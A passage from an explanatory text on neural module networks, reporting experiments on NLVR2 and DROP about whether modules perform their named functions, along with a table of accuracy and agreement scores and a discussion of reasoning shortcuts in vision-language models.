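These models did not transfer anything, however. Each trained on a large dataset that followed one unusual convention throughout, and each would presumably get many ordinary questions wrong. A person can treat a row of cubes as one thing in one sentence and count the individual cubes in the next. A model would need some signal in the question to choose between these two ways of counting, and neither version of the training data contained one. Even within its own convention, each model got about one in ten of the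 changed questions wrong.

### Do modules do what their names say?

A module called "find dogs" may do something other than find dogs if it is trained only on answers. Subramanian and colleagues checked this on NLVR2, a dataset in which a system must decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. They gave the module network the correct programs. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the things each module should pick out, and the researchers compared these with the boxes to which the module gave a probability above one half.

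The sentence "All the dogs are black" has the program equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))). In one such example, "find" missed a dog because it was already doing part of the filtering. If "find" returned only black dogs, exact counts would always be equal, and the program would judge the sentence true for any image. A learned counting module can compensate for the mistake, and in this example the final answer was correct.

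In the table, agreement is the F1 score, which combines the share of the module's boxes that were right with the share of the right boxes that it found. A perfect match would score 1, but the detector's boxes limit the score to 0.89.

| Network | Accuracy | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no modules | 71.7% | not applicable |
| Modules, flexible counting network | 71.2% | 0.11 |
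| Modules, plain sum | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules, count that merges boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, each module sees only its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, "find" and "filter" trained separately first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network was the one whose modules performed their intended functions worst. Its counting network had access to the image, so it could find and filter objects by itself. In one case it returned the correct count of three although the "find" module's output was meaningless. Simply summing the scores encourages the earlier modules to produce correct ones, but lowers accuracy by three points.

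Giving each module only its own words also helped, for the same reason that context hurt GLT on CLOSURE. LXMERT's representation of a word carries information from the whole sentence. In a sentence about llamas eating, "find llamas" found none, presumably because it was searching for eating llamas and there weren't any. The module found the llamas correctly when it received only its own word. The best version still did poorly on rare objects, scoring 0.05 on safety pins compared with 0.71 on dogs.

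On NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues tested networks on programs longer than those in training, programs with more filters, and programs that combined two modules which had not occurred together. The network with the lowest agreement tended to do best. This doesn't fit the usual argument for module networks, that modules which do their own jobs should cope better with new combinations. But even the highest agreement was only about half of the maximum, so the experiment compares poor modules with very poor ones.

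The result was different on DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages. Subramanian and colleagues trained a module network on questions that need "maximum" and "greater than", and tested it on "minimum" and "less than", using the correct programs throughout. It scored 32.3. When training also supervised the outputs of some modules, such as the one that finds the number belonging to a phrase, the score rose to 78.3. Picking the smallest number is easy if an earlier module has linked each number to the right event, but a module that had learned some other way to produce the maximum would not help find the minimum.

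A model can score perfectly in training and still have learned the wrong meanings, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. The models that mixed up cubes and cylinders on CLEVR-CoGenT could usually still tell whether two shapes matched, so training only on that kind of question would not correct the mistake. Correcting it requires questions whose answers depend on the difference, such as "What shape is it?"

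Large general models show a related fault, although they have no named modules to inspect. BedBench fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 800 examples until it could report the number of blocks of every colour for 68.6% of objects. The model then had to name the most common colours, which follow directly from those counts. It got 35.0% right from the images and 74.2% when it was given its own counts as text. On objects where those counts were exactly right, it got 99.4%. An executor like LEFT's would use the same scores for both questions, so its answers would at least agree with each other.
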